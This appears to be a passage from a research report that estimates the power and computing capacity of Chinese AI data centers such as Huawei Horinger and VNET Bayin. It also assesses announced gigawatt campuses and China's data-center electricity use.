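Epoch AI projects 700 MW and 388,000 H100e for September 2027, though it says the nine buildings may not all be running until early 2028. The western buildings have taken around two years from land clearing to operation, compared with one for the eastern ones. The projection also requires the five buildings that Epoch AI doesn't yet count to be much larger than the four operational ones, adding 479 MW at an average of 96 MW each, compared with 55 MW. VNET's broader plan for 10 gigawatts by 2036 is separate and much less certain.

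### Huawei Horinger

The evidence for Horinger is the best of the three. Huawei owns the chips there and makes its own AI chips, so an outsider can be fairly sure they are Ascends. Epoch AI has also seen signs of heat at every building it counts as operational.

| Building | Zone | Operational from | IT power | Computing capacity | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 11, 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e | Turning fans, later water vapor |
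| 4 | South | May 12, 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e | Turning fans, parked cars |
| 5 | South | August 18, 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e | Turning fans |
| 2 | West | December 22, 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e | Official acceptance notice |
| 6 | South | February 17, 2028 (estimate) | 135 MW | 37,000 H100e | Under construction in August 2026 |

Each building's figures are the differences between successive campus totals on Epoch AI's page. Buildings 1, 4 and 5 make up the current totals of 170 MW and 81,000 H100e. This computing capacity is about 5% of that of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's latest data.

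The data halls in all three zones have three stories and look nearly identical from the side, but their roofs differ. Cottier and Bye compared two North Zone buildings with two South Zone buildings in images from August 18, 2026. One northern roof had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the other had no cooling equipment they could make out. The southern roofs had many more towers and chillers. The equipment in both zones hadn't changed for at least six months, so the northern buildings didn't seem to be due for more. With so little cooling, the North Zone probably has few AI servers.

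Huawei's documents support the idea that the other two zones are for AI. They describe the campus's "hypernode" servers, which link many chips together and are mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye still expect Huawei to use the campus for a variety of customers and applications.

The chip estimates are based on what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They assume a mixture of 910Cs and older 910Bs in Building 1, and only 910Cs in the others. The three operational buildings are estimated to hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Those 910Cs would be around 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

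Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for the campus. The lower end is less than half the central estimate, and the upper end is about 75% above it. Epoch AI's page on Bayin gives no interval. Applying the same proportions to Bayin's estimate would give roughly 55,000 to 214,000 H100e, but the true uncertainty is probably greater because Bayin's owner and chips are less certain.

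### How the Horinger estimate fell by almost a third

Epoch AI's figures for Horinger were much higher two months before the November estimate. Globaia's copy of the database, made on September 4, 2026, listed 241.8 MW, 117,231 H100e and 154,747 chips, all of them 910Cs. Comparing the two versions building by building shows roughly where the reduction came from.

| Change | IT power | Computing capacity |
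|---|---|---|
| Estimate of September 4, 2026 | 241.8 MW | 117,200 H100e |
| Building 2 no longer operational | −54.9 MW | −26,500 H100e |
| Less power in Buildings 1, 4 and 5 | −16.9 MW | −8,200 H100e |
| Some 910Bs in Building 1, and rounding | none | −1,500 H100e |
| Estimate of November 6, 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |

Building 2 accounts for about three-quarters of the drop. In the September version, the building began operating in February 2026, three months after Epoch AI thought the structure was complete. Epoch AI now counts from the local government's acceptance notice in September and expects the building to start operating in late December, more than ten months later than in the earlier version.

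The smaller reduction in the other buildings probably combines two larger changes, a higher estimate of what they could hold and a new correction for empty racks. In November, the cooling model gave 286 MW for Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5, which is 18% more than the September total for the same four. Epoch AI then multiplied the result by the area's rack occupancy rate of about 76%, leaving 216 MW. The notes in the September copy don't mention rack occupancy, so Epoch AI seems to have added that correction between the two versions.

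The 910B does less arithmetic than the 910C but also uses less power, so replacing a few megawatts of one with the other has little effect on the total.

The new dates change estimates of the campus's past size even more than its present size. The September version lists three operational buildings at Horinger in early March 2026, with 73,000 H100e, while the November version lists only Building 1, with 19,000. Part of the difference comes from Building 4, whose start moved from July 2025 to May 2026 because it still looked unfinished in March. It could have been running at partial capacity before May, which the timeline doesn't count, so the true figure for March may lie between the two.

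The September version also described Building 3 as finished in June 2026, with landscaping complete, but the November version says construction had not begun in August. Building 3 was never counted in the computing total of 81,000 H100e, so the correction didn't change that figure.

Both totals are well inside Cottier and Bye's 90% interval, so a revision of this size isn't surprising. But the revision does make Bayin's dates look less secure. The three-month rule gave almost exactly the right date for Horinger's Building 1, but its dates were seven weeks too early for Building 5 and about ten months too early for Buildings 2 and 4. A ten-month error at Bayin would move the start of Buildings 2, 4 and 5 from late 2025 to September and October 2026.

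### The occupancy correction and the gap between the two Ascend sites

The 76% rate covers the whole Horinger New Area, where banks and telecom operators also have data centers. Huawei's AI halls could be much fuller than a bank's, since AI chips are scarce and expensive. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls the general picture of empty Chinese data centers one of the market's two "lazy assumptions". Its model of the country is based on more than 1,000 facilities. If Huawei had filled every rack in its three operational buildings, the campus would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

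The correction could also be too small. Building 5 accounts for almost half of the current estimate. Its fans were turning for the first time in August 2026, but that doesn't show that Huawei had filled three-quarters of the racks.

The 76% occupancy rate, right or not, makes the figures for Horinger and Bayin hard to compare. Epoch AI applies it to Horinger's power as well as its chips, so the 170 MW is the IT power of only the racks it thinks are in use. The rooftop equipment suggests about 224 MW for the same three buildings. Epoch AI mentions no occupancy correction for Bayin, where the 221 MW seems to be the full capacity of the halls.

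| | VNET Bayin | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| IT power before any occupancy correction | 221 MW | 224 MW |
| Rack occupancy rate used | none mentioned | 76% |
| IT power in the estimate | 221 MW | 170 MW |
| Implied IT power per 910C | about 1,365 W | about 1,563 W |
| Computing capacity | 123,000 H100e | 81,000 H100e |

Bayin and Horinger have different ratios of H100e to megawatts because their power per chip differs. In the September data, every building at Horinger had about 485 H100e per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch AI used a fixed 1,563 watts for each 910C. Adding some 910Bs later lowered the average slightly, to about 480. Bayin's ratio of 557 implies about 1,365 watts per chip, if Epoch AI assumes the same throughput for the chip at both sites.

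Dividing those figures by Epoch AI's standard overhead of 1.74 gives chip ratings of roughly 900 and 785 watts. Huawei hasn't published a rating that would show which is right. Its 384-chip machine reportedly draws 1,456 watts per chip, including the rest of the system, which is about halfway between the two figures before the division.

Bayin and Horinger have nearly the same estimated cooling capacity. The published figures give Bayin about 50% more computing because Epoch AI assumed different occupancy rates and power per chip for the two campuses, which the images can't show. Using the same assumptions for both removes the gap. Bayin would have about 81,000 H100e under Horinger's assumptions, and Horinger would have about 125,000 under Bayin's, so there is no good reason to think that Bayin is that much larger.

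Bayin's total would be lower still if its racks were in operation at the same rate as those across Ulanqab. About 64% of the racks built in the city were in operation in October 2026, and applying that rate would leave Bayin with about 79,000 H100e, even assuming the lower power per chip. As in Horinger, a citywide average may not be representative of one new AI campus.

### Building 6 and the move to newer chips

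Building 6 is the only one at Horinger whose estimate starts from a reported number of chips. It can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerator cards from Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes they will be 950DTs and applies the same occupancy rate as elsewhere on the campus:

100,000 chips × 0.76 × 0.505 H100e per chip ≈ 38,000 H100e

Epoch AI's campus total rises by about 37,000 H100e, from 104,000 to 141,000. Notebookcheck reports that a planned Huawei system of 8,192 950DTs delivers 8 EFLOPS at FP8, or about 977 × 10^12 operations per second per chip. At that speed, 76,000 chips equal about 37,500 H100e, which is nearly the same increase.

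Building 6 would have a surprisingly low ratio of computing to power. At Epoch AI's figure of 135 MW, it would provide about 280 H100e per megawatt, little more than half the ratio in the buildings with 910Cs. It would use over 60% more power than Building 5 and have slightly less computing capacity. The gap is partly an effect of the measure, because the 950DT can train in FP8 and the 910C can't. For a developer who has to train with 16-bit numbers on the 910C, the older buildings provide only about 240 H100e per megawatt, so Building 6 would have the higher ratio.

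The February 2028 opening date for Building 6 is based on the average of two construction times. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, while Epoch AI expects a similar Huawei building in Wuhu to take 550 days. Together, the opening date and the average imply that work on the shell began around May 2026. Building 6 would be running in November 2027 at the faster pace, or in May 2028 at the slower one. Its computing capacity will depend on whether Huawei installs 950DTs, as Epoch AI assumes, or newer chips.

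The same change of chips could reduce the projection for Bayin by a third. Epoch AI projects 388,000 H100e, assuming that the campus will keep its present ratio of computing to power. Reaching that figure would take about 350,000 more 910Cs, but Huawei is moving to the 950 series. If the remaining 479 MW went to 950DTs at Building 6's ratio, Bayin would reach about 257,000 H100e at 700 MW.

Huawei's plans for Horinger beyond Building 6 are vague. Epoch AI cites one report that the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings in a second phase, but hasn't confirmed the report. By August 2026, Huawei had started only one new AI building there.

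### Wuhu and other candidates

Cottier and Bye searched the major hubs, examined several of the leading candidates in depth, and concluded that only Bayin and Huawei's campus in Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. That would put Wuhu at around 80,000 H100e or more, with the same wide uncertainty.

Wuhu is the most promising site for a fourth detailed estimate. Gizmochina (2025) reported that Huawei launched its first "supernode", a 384-chip machine, there in April 2025. Because Huawei is the owner, the obvious assumption is that the chips are Ascends, as at Horinger. But TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* describes a 760-acre "data island" in the Yangtze basin, on former rice fields, that Huawei shares with China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. An analyst has to identify Huawei's halls before counting their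 cooling equipment, or the estimate could include a telecom operator's ordinary servers.

Huawei's claims for Gui'an are larger but harder to believe. Gizmochina reported a cluster of 432 supernodes and 160,000 cards that had run for more than two years without major incidents. The two counts agree, since 432 supernodes with 384 cards each would hold about 166,000 cards. If the cards were all 910Cs, they would equal roughly 126,000 H100e and need about 240 MW, more than the current estimate for any of the three measured campuses.

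The dates don't fit, however, because Huawei wasn't yet making the 910C in quantity two years before August 2025. The figure of 160,000 may be the largest cluster that Huawei's design allows, and the operating record may be that of older equipment at the same site. Cottier and Bye don't name Gui'an among the campuses likely to match Horinger. Counting the cooling towers at Gui'an would be a good test of the claim, because 240 MW of AI servers would need more cooling than Horinger's three operational buildings have combined.

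## Checking announced gigawatt campuses

Several Chinese companies have announced AI campuses of a gigawatt or more, over four times the estimated IT power of any of the three measured campuses. iFeng's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, said on July 31 that a site that size would be far larger than any a Chinese company then operated.

### Questions to ask about an announcement

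The first check is who is making the claim and what they gain from it. A local government wants to attract more investors, and a landlord wants customers. A listed company also cares about its share price, but its directors are legally responsible for the contents of its stock-exchange filings, so filings tend to be more careful than press releases.

The next thing to check is whether the megawatts are IT power or facility power. Some figures instead describe the wind and solar farms that supply the data center.

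The last thing to check is how far the project has got, and on what date.

| Stage | Good evidence | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | The agreement itself, or a filing that describes it | Approval, land and money |
| Funded | Cash or signed loans that cover the next phase | Money for the chips |
| Grid-connected | A working substation at the site | Power for later phases |
| Built | Satellite images or a visit | Servers |
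| Fitted with chips | Delivery records, or a statement from the chip owner | Networking and testing |
| Running | Signs of heat over several months | Proof that the heat comes from AI chips |

Projects don't always go through these stages in order. For example, a developer may start work on a first phase without having the money for the rest.

Most announced capacity in Inner Mongolia, as in China overall, is still at an early stage. The region plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing infrastructure, but operating projects made up only 7.46% of that in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). Many of the other projects are new, so the low share doesn't mean they will fail.

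### Envision's Galaxy campus

Envision, a wind turbine maker, opened its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab on August 6, 2026. Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) gave the planned total as 2 gigawatts, with room for a million GPUs. Envision had delivered 120 megawatts of that.

Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) toured the campus in September, and their *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* is the best account of it. It describes a plan for up to 800 MW of IT power in four phases, all for two unnamed internet companies. By then, Envision had built the first phase in less than a year at a fifth of American costs. The rest was still under construction, and Envision expects to finish it by the end of 2027.

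| Figure | What it probably measures | State |
|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | IT power of the first phase | Delivered in August 2026 |
| 800 MW | IT power of all four phases | Due by the end of 2027 |
| 2 GW | Renewable generation for the campus, or a larger future campus | Planned, at least in part |
| 3 GW | All of Envision's data center plans in Inner Mongolia | Planned |
| 5 GW | Envision's worldwide target for desert sites | Target for 2030 |
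| 1 million chips | The most the finished site could hold | Design figure |

One possible explanation for the 2 GW figure is that it refers to the renewable energy capacity behind the data center. *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China* (Lu, 2026) reports that an Envision spokesperson described it this way. This would fit an 800 MW campus. Wind farms produce perhaps a third of their maximum output on average, so 2 GW of turbines would supply an average of about 670 MW. A campus with 800 MW of IT power, a peak PUE of 1.2 and a load factor of 0.7 would use about the same amount.

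The million chips fit better with 2 GW of data center capacity than with 800 MW. Epoch AI's estimate for Building 6 in Horinger implies about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power for each of Huawei's 950DT chips, so a million of them would need around 1.8 GW. An 800 MW campus would hold about 450,000. Fitting a million chips into 800 MW would leave 800 watts for each, which is about what Nvidia's weak H20 needs, but Envision says the campus is meant for Chinese chips.

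Envision's campus in Inner Mongolia doesn't have its million chips yet. According to w.media's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia*, the company's press release gives a million chips and a million petaflops of computing as the figures for the site "when fully built". Some reports left out that condition. A million petaflops would have been more than half of China's AI computing in March 2026, and a million chips is more than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by then.

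Envision's figures allow for one petaflop per chip, which is the 8-bit speed of Huawei's 950 series. At that speed, the finished site would have about 505,000 H100e. If every rack were full, the first 120 MW could support roughly 34,000 H100e with 950DTs or 65,000 with 910Cs.

It is less clear how much of the first phase is running. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* says Envision has allocated the 120 MW to two Chinese technology companies, but that doesn't show the companies have installed their servers. Tan and colleagues saw a new type of power system working in one 5 MW hall, but they don't say how many chips the campus had.

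Satellite images could help check Galaxy's capacity, but the usual search for rows of chillers could miss most of the campus because it has no central chiller plant. Its air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers share one water loop, so an analyst would have to estimate capacity from whatever equipment cools that water.

### Z.ai's gigawatt site

Z.ai has reportedly finished a 1-gigawatt data center and switched on part of it. The claim comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg in the summer of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. The person said the site uses only Chinese chips and will train the GLM models that Z.ai develops, but didn't reveal its location, cost, construction timeline or chip supplier. Some reporting on Ulanqab places the project in that area, but that location is too imprecise to find the site in satellite images.

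Huawei is the most likely supplier. Z.ai reportedly trained its GLM-5.2 model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, and a US trade blacklist has barred the company from legally buying Nvidia chips since January 2025.

The site is very unlikely to be full. A gigawatt of IT power could run about 720,000 Ascend 910Cs. If the gigawatt is facility power and the peak PUE is 1.4, it could run about 510,000. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's shipments of AI chips in 2025 at around 812,000, so Z.ai would have needed 63 to 88% of a year's output to fill the site. Epoch AI's estimates for Bayin and Horinger already account for some 267,000 910Cs.

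The same source said Z.ai has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster of 10,000 910Cs needs about 14 MW of IT power, so five would need about 70 MW, and they may not all be at the new site. The reported gigawatt is more likely to be the size of the buildings or the planned power supply than the power the site's chips use now.

The site may also be unfinished. iFeng reported on July 31 that Z.ai was still building its gigawatt project. Both accounts trace back to Bloomberg, so they don't confirm each other. Without a location, outsiders can't check either one.

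### DeepSeek's plan for Ulanqab

The DeepSeek story began in April 2026, when the company first advertised jobs in Ulanqab, for a data center delivery manager and an operations engineer, according to Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026). The city government publicized the advertisements, and its data bureau began listing DeepSeek among the companies with model-training projects in the city. Huxiu concludes that DeepSeek was probably already using other companies' data centers there.

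Bloomberg first reported the gigawatt plan at the end of July. Its unnamed sources said DeepSeek wanted to add 1 gigawatt in Ulanqab, partly in its own buildings and partly in rented space, and that at least some of it would start operating in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek didn't respond to Bloomberg, but it had advertised for staff to help build a gigawatt-scale data center park. The advertisement is the best evidence that the company intends to build at that scale.

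On August 8, China Daily's *Ulanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) cited several sources who said that DeepSeek and the city were in talks but had not committed to the project. Meanwhile, DeepSeek was renting a limited amount of equipment from local providers.

In September, TechNode (2026) relayed a report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data center it was building in Inner Mongolia. Those chips would need about 280 MW of IT power and provide 81,000 H100e of computing, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's whole Horinger campus in November. DeepSeek wants them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. The timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan.

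DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in June, according to People's Daily Online's *AIの未来を照らす中国西部の風力・太陽エネルギー* (2026). At Epoch AI's rate of $26 million per megawatt for servers and networks, the first 160,000 chips would cost roughly that much. A full gigawatt would cost several times more, so DeepSeek would need to borrow, raise more money or let other companies own much of the hardware.

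Rented space can be counted twice. If DeepSeek leases halls from a landlord in Ulanqab, the same megawatts could appear in both companies' plans.

### VNET, GDS and Jinko Power

VNET, the landlord at Bayin, has the largest plan and has already built part of it. Epoch AI describes Bayin as part of Hyperscale 2.0, VNET's 10-gigawatt project to build three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036. Bayin's estimated 221 MW is about 2% of the planned 10 gigawatts, and the 700 MW projected for September 2027 would be 7%.

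VNET would then have to add about 1 GW a year until the end of 2036. Bayin is on course to add around 270 MW a year between December 2025 and September 2027. Three clusters growing at that pace would add about 820 MW a year, so the construction target is ambitious but not absurd. Filling the halls with chips would be harder, because 10 GW could run about 7 million Huawei 910Cs, almost nine times the number of AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025.

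GDS, another large landlord, has signed a strategic cooperation agreement with Ulanqab. It plans to invest more than 30 billion yuan over five years in "GW-scale" data centers, according to BTW Media's *GDS Builds GW-Scale AI Cluster Powered by Green Energy in Ulanqab*. Despite the headline, the article gives no figure for built capacity, and its only listed source is a Chinese news report.

Jinko Power, a solar farm developer that had never built a data center, announced plans for a 1-gigawatt center in Zhongwei costing 24.5 billion yuan. Its shares rose about 40% that week, according to Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026).

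Jinko Power was far more cautious in its stock-exchange filing of April 17. It called the agreement a framework and said the size, cost and phases were preliminary and "not a commitment". The project still needed national approval, land, partners and outside funding. Jinko Power also warned that it lacked experience with data centers and might change the plan substantially or drop it.

According to the filing, the gigawatt is IT power, planned in phases of 400, 300 and 300 MW and spread over about 50,000 racks. That averages 20 kilowatts per rack, more than an ordinary cloud rack draws but less than most AI racks do. Jinko Power would provide the buildings and power, but no servers, chips or switches. It plans to build only as customers sign up, so the later phases depend on demand.

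Money is another obstacle. The first phase would cost about 10 billion yuan, while the company had 5.8 billion in cash and deposits at the end of 2025, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese solar giant Jinko to supply power to desert AI data center*. Several banks were reportedly considering loans. Replying to a regulatory letter from the Shanghai Stock Exchange about the project, Jinko Power said the first phase would bring its debts to 67.1% of its assets, according to GMT8 Press' *Jinko Technology's response to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's regulatory letter* (2026). In July, the company forecast a loss of 177 to 246 million yuan for the first half of 2026, after a profit of 123 million a year earlier.

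Nikkei Asia reported in June that construction would start in 2026 and end by 2028. TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* reports that Jinko Power has since signed a cooperation agreement with the AI company SenseTime. There is no good evidence that construction has begun in Zhongwei.

Jinko Power's plan works out to 24.5 million yuan per megawatt without servers, which can be used to check other Chinese investment figures. At that price, GDS's 30 billion yuan would pay for about 1.2 GW of buildings and power equipment, which fits its "GW-scale" description. Inner Mongolia's 731 billion yuan, divided by the 25 GW of announced projects that Tan and colleagues count there, comes to 29 million yuan per megawatt. That is close to Jinko's figure, so the region's total probably leaves out most of the chips, which would cost several times as much as the buildings.

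### The plans for restricted Nvidia chips in the west

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported on plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. Its reporters had studied investment approvals, tenders and company filings. The documents named the H100 and H200.

About 70% of the chips were meant for one state-owned data center in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. Most of the other projects were much smaller. The energy company Nyocor, for example, planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, starting with 250. Yiwu would need around 110 MW of facility power and all 39 centers about 160 MW, using Epoch AI's rule of doubling the chips' rated power. The power is modest by 2026 standards, but 115,000 H100s would have almost as much computing as Epoch AI estimates for Bayin.

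Reporters confirmed that construction was under way on the edge of Yiwu, near a large solar power tower, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. They found no proof that the chips had arrived or that anyone had a way to get them, so "secures" in the headline overstates the evidence.

The number of chips was the least believable part of the plans. Two senior officials from the Biden administration thought China had about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips, less than a third of what Yiwu alone was meant to have. People familiar with American investigations doubted that any smuggling network could supply more than 100,000 of them.

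Xinjiang did have some working capacity. Chinese government statements cited by Bloomberg described a data center with 24,000 petaflops that served Chongqing and other cities. Tom's Hardware equates this to about 12,000 H100s, which is right if the petaflops are 8-bit. If they are 16-bit, as in the national statistics, the equivalent would be about 24,000 H100s.

No public report since then seems to have confirmed that the 115,000 chips reached the 39 sites. Chinese policy has also moved against the plans, since the 2025 guidelines on domestic chips presumably cover the state-owned center in Yiwu. The buildings may still have opened with Huawei chips, and Chongqing's 2026 plan to get computing from a base in Xinjiang suggests that data centers in the region are still in use. However, the documents Bloomberg found are no longer a good guide to what the buildings contain.

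### Empty halls and scarce chips

The western plans came when many new Chinese data centers had few customers. Local governments, state-backed companies and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and over 150 were operating, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. The article summarizes an MIT Technology Review investigation that cited industry reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. That figure is an upper estimate, so it shouldn't be used as a national average.

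Developers rushed to build data centers after ChatGPT created excitement about AI. Many planned for training, but demand was shifting to inference, which often needs different chips and locations. Some centers were out of date before they fully opened, and GPU rental prices collapsed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*.

By 2026 the big AI companies were short of computing. Moonshot, one of DeepSeek's rivals, stopped taking new subscribers after launching its Kimi K3 model to save its computing for existing ones. BTW Media reports that the average AI order for data center space now exceeds 50 MW and that contracts run 8 to 15 years. Tan and colleagues also reject the common view that Inner Mongolia's data halls sit empty, based on their own data for the region.

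Even so, computing can be scarce while racks like those in Ulanqab sit empty, because a developer can put up a building faster than Huawei can make chips to fill it. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, was running its most advanced stable process at over 93% of capacity, and the fast memory the chips need was also scarce. Some older centers also have the wrong equipment or poor network connections, so a company like Moonshot couldn't simply move in.

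An empty hall in 2025 was therefore fairly good evidence of weak demand, but in 2026 it could just as easily be empty because its chips haven't arrived. A signed tenant is no longer enough to show that a new campus will get its servers on time.

### Announced, built and running capacity

The figures below are IT power unless marked otherwise. Adding the announced figures together could count some capacity twice, because some of DeepSeek's planned capacity may be in another company's buildings.

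| Project | Announced | Built | Confirmed running | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envision Galaxy | 800 MW, or 2,000 MW in some reports | 120 MW | Power system working in one 5 MW hall; chips unconfirmed | September 2026 |
| Z.ai | 1,000 MW, type of power unclear | 1,000 MW according to one unnamed source | None; the source says part is on | Summer 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | About 1,000 MW, type of power unclear | None confirmed | None | September 2026 |
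| VNET's three clusters | 10,000 MW by 2036, type of power unclear | 221 MW at Bayin, estimated | Up to 221 MW, based on assumed start dates | October 2026 |
| GDS, Ulanqab | "GW-scale", type of power unclear | None confirmed | None | Undated agreement |
| Jinko Power, Zhongwei | 1,000 MW | None confirmed | None | July 2026 |
| 39 western centers | About 160 MW of facility power, calculated from the planned chips | Construction seen at Yiwu, capacity unknown | None with the planned chips | July 2025 |

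## How much electricity the sites use

One formula converts a site's capacity into the electricity it uses in a year:

Annual energy = IT power × PUE × load factor × 8,760 hours

The table applies it to a site with 170 MW of IT power, about the size of Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei or Huawei's in Horinger. The load factors are the ends of the range Epoch AI considers typical. The PUE values are 1.2, the limit for new sites in the western hubs, and 1.48, the national average around the end of 2023, according to Yuan (2025), *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. Results are in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours.

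| | Load factor 0.6 | Load factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| PUE 1.2 | 1.07 TWh | 1.43 TWh |
| PUE 1.48 | 1.32 TWh | 1.76 TWh |

In this estimate, the load factor affects total electricity use more than the PUE does. Raising the load factor from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 33% to the total, while going from the better PUE to the worse one adds 23%. The difference is larger at a new campus in the north, where the PUE is probably between 1.1 and 1.25.

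For an outsider, the largest uncertainty is usually the IT power. With Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, the site's IT power is between 121 and 238 MW. Combining the extremes of all three inputs gives a range of 0.8 to 2.5 TWh a year.

Companies' statements about how busy their chips are don't narrow this range much. Alibaba Cloud's manager in Ulanqab told Chen of Yicai that no computing card there sits idle. That would suggest a high load factor, but a busy chip can still draw well below its rated power, for example while it waits for data from memory. According to Zhao, Fan and Han in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, some Chinese data centers reach 80% utilization immediately, while others stay at 10 to 20% for years.

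### PUE rules and reported values

National targets from 2024 called for an average PUE below 1.5 by the end of 2025 and for data centers to use at least 60% of their capacity, according to Rystad Energy's analysis *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. A PUE limit of 1.2 now applies to new projects in every hub, and new large sites elsewhere must reach 1.25. The best sites in the world achieve 1.04 to 1.07 in favorable climates.

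Companies in the north report PUE values well below the limits. Huxiu's *在乌兰察布，89个数据中心跟羊抢水喝* (2026), a critical column on Ulanqab's water supply, collects several examples. Alibaba reports an average of 1.187 for the data centers it built itself, and public information on the video company Kuaishou's site in Ulanqab gives 1.08 to 1.15. These values are plausible for such a cold place. But a new hall may have a higher PUE than it was designed for, because pumps, fans and transformers use some electricity even when most of the racks are empty.

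At a load factor of 0.7, cutting the PUE of the 170 MW site from 1.48 to 1.2 would save about 290 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, or 19% of its electricity. But PUE doesn't measure the efficiency of the chips, so a data center using Huawei's machines can have an excellent PUE and still need far more electricity than one using Nvidia's would for the same work.

### National consumption

Internet data services, a category in China's official statistics, used 89.2 TWh of electricity from January to October 2026, 40.8% more than a year earlier, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). They accounted for 1.0% of the country's electricity use but about 8% of the growth in demand. If use continues at October's rate of almost 10 TWh a month, the total for 2026 will be around 109 TWh.

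The same growth rates imply about 78 TWh for 2025. National consumption that year was 10,368 TWh, according to China Information News's *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026), so the category used about 0.75% of the total. Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026) reports that the category used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, close to its total for all of 2024.

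Electricity use by "internet data services" is a different measure from electricity use by data centers. Xinhua's *从前三季度用电量看经济发展新动能* (2026) reports that in the five southern provinces served by China Southern Power Grid, the category's use rose 55.1% in the first three quarters of 2026, while use at several hundred monitored data centers rose 26.8%. The category probably leaves out data centers whose owners belong to another industry, such as banks. Part of its growth could come from utilities moving existing customers into it.

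Other organizations try to estimate the electricity used by all data centers. According to Yuan, the International Energy Agency (IEA) put Chinese use at 100 TWh in 2024. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected an increase of about 175 TWh by 2030. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports a much higher forecast from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

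| Source | What it covers | Recent use | Use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Energy Administration | "Internet data services" | About 78 TWh in 2025 (calculated) | No forecast |
| IEA | Data centers | 100 TWh in 2024 | About 275 TWh |
| Selvaraju and colleagues | Data centers, including announced projects | About 124 TWh in 2025 (1.2% of national use) | 289 TWh |
| Zhao and colleagues | "Computing" | 196 TWh in 2025 | 500 TWh, or up to 700 |
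| Wood Mackenzie, in China Daily | Data centers | About 200 TWh (calculated) | 774 TWh |

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025. If China's share was still 25%, as the IEA estimated for 2024, its data centers used about 121 TWh, which is close to Rystad's figure and in line with the lower estimates.

Rystad's capacity estimates allow a rough check on its energy figures. China had 32 gigawatts (GW) of data centers at the end of 2025 and should have 40 GW at the end of 2026. Announced projects would bring the total to just over 60 GW by 2030. Running 60 GW at full power all year would take 526 TWh, so Rystad's forecast of 289 TWh implies a load factor of 0.55. The same calculation for 2025 gives 0.44.

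Both load factors are below Epoch AI's range of 0.6 to 0.8, but that range is for large AI sites, while a national average includes many half-empty halls. The calculation also assumes that Rystad's gigawatts are facility power. If they are IT power and the average PUE is 1.3, the load factor in 2030 would be only 0.42, which would be harder to explain during a shortage of computing.

The estimate of 196 TWh for 2025 would mean a load factor of 0.7 for the same 32 GW. That is also possible, so we can't tell from the capacity figure which total is right. Official estimates have been inconsistent for years. Yuan cites one of 200 TWh for 2020 and a later one of 77 TWh for 2022. Consumption certainly didn't fall by more than half in between, so the two estimates must cover different things.

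Forecasts for 2030 differ mainly in how much construction they assume. Rystad counts announced projects and says more are likely to follow. To use the 774 TWh that Wood Mackenzie forecasts, China would need about 160 GW of capacity at Rystad's load factor, and even at a load factor of 0.8 it would need 110 GW. Reaching 160 GW would mean adding about 30 GW a year from 2027 to 2030, compared with 8 GW in 2026. A year earlier, Wood Mackenzie's forecast for 2030 was 479 TWh, according to TechRadar's *China's data centres will reportedly use more power than South Korea*, so the 774 TWh figure is best treated as a very uncertain upper estimate.

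### How much of the electricity AI uses

AI probably accounts for between a fifth and a half of the electricity that Chinese data centers use. Official statistics don't report it separately, and substation meters measure AI servers and ordinary ones together, so any figure has to come from classifying buildings or counting chips.

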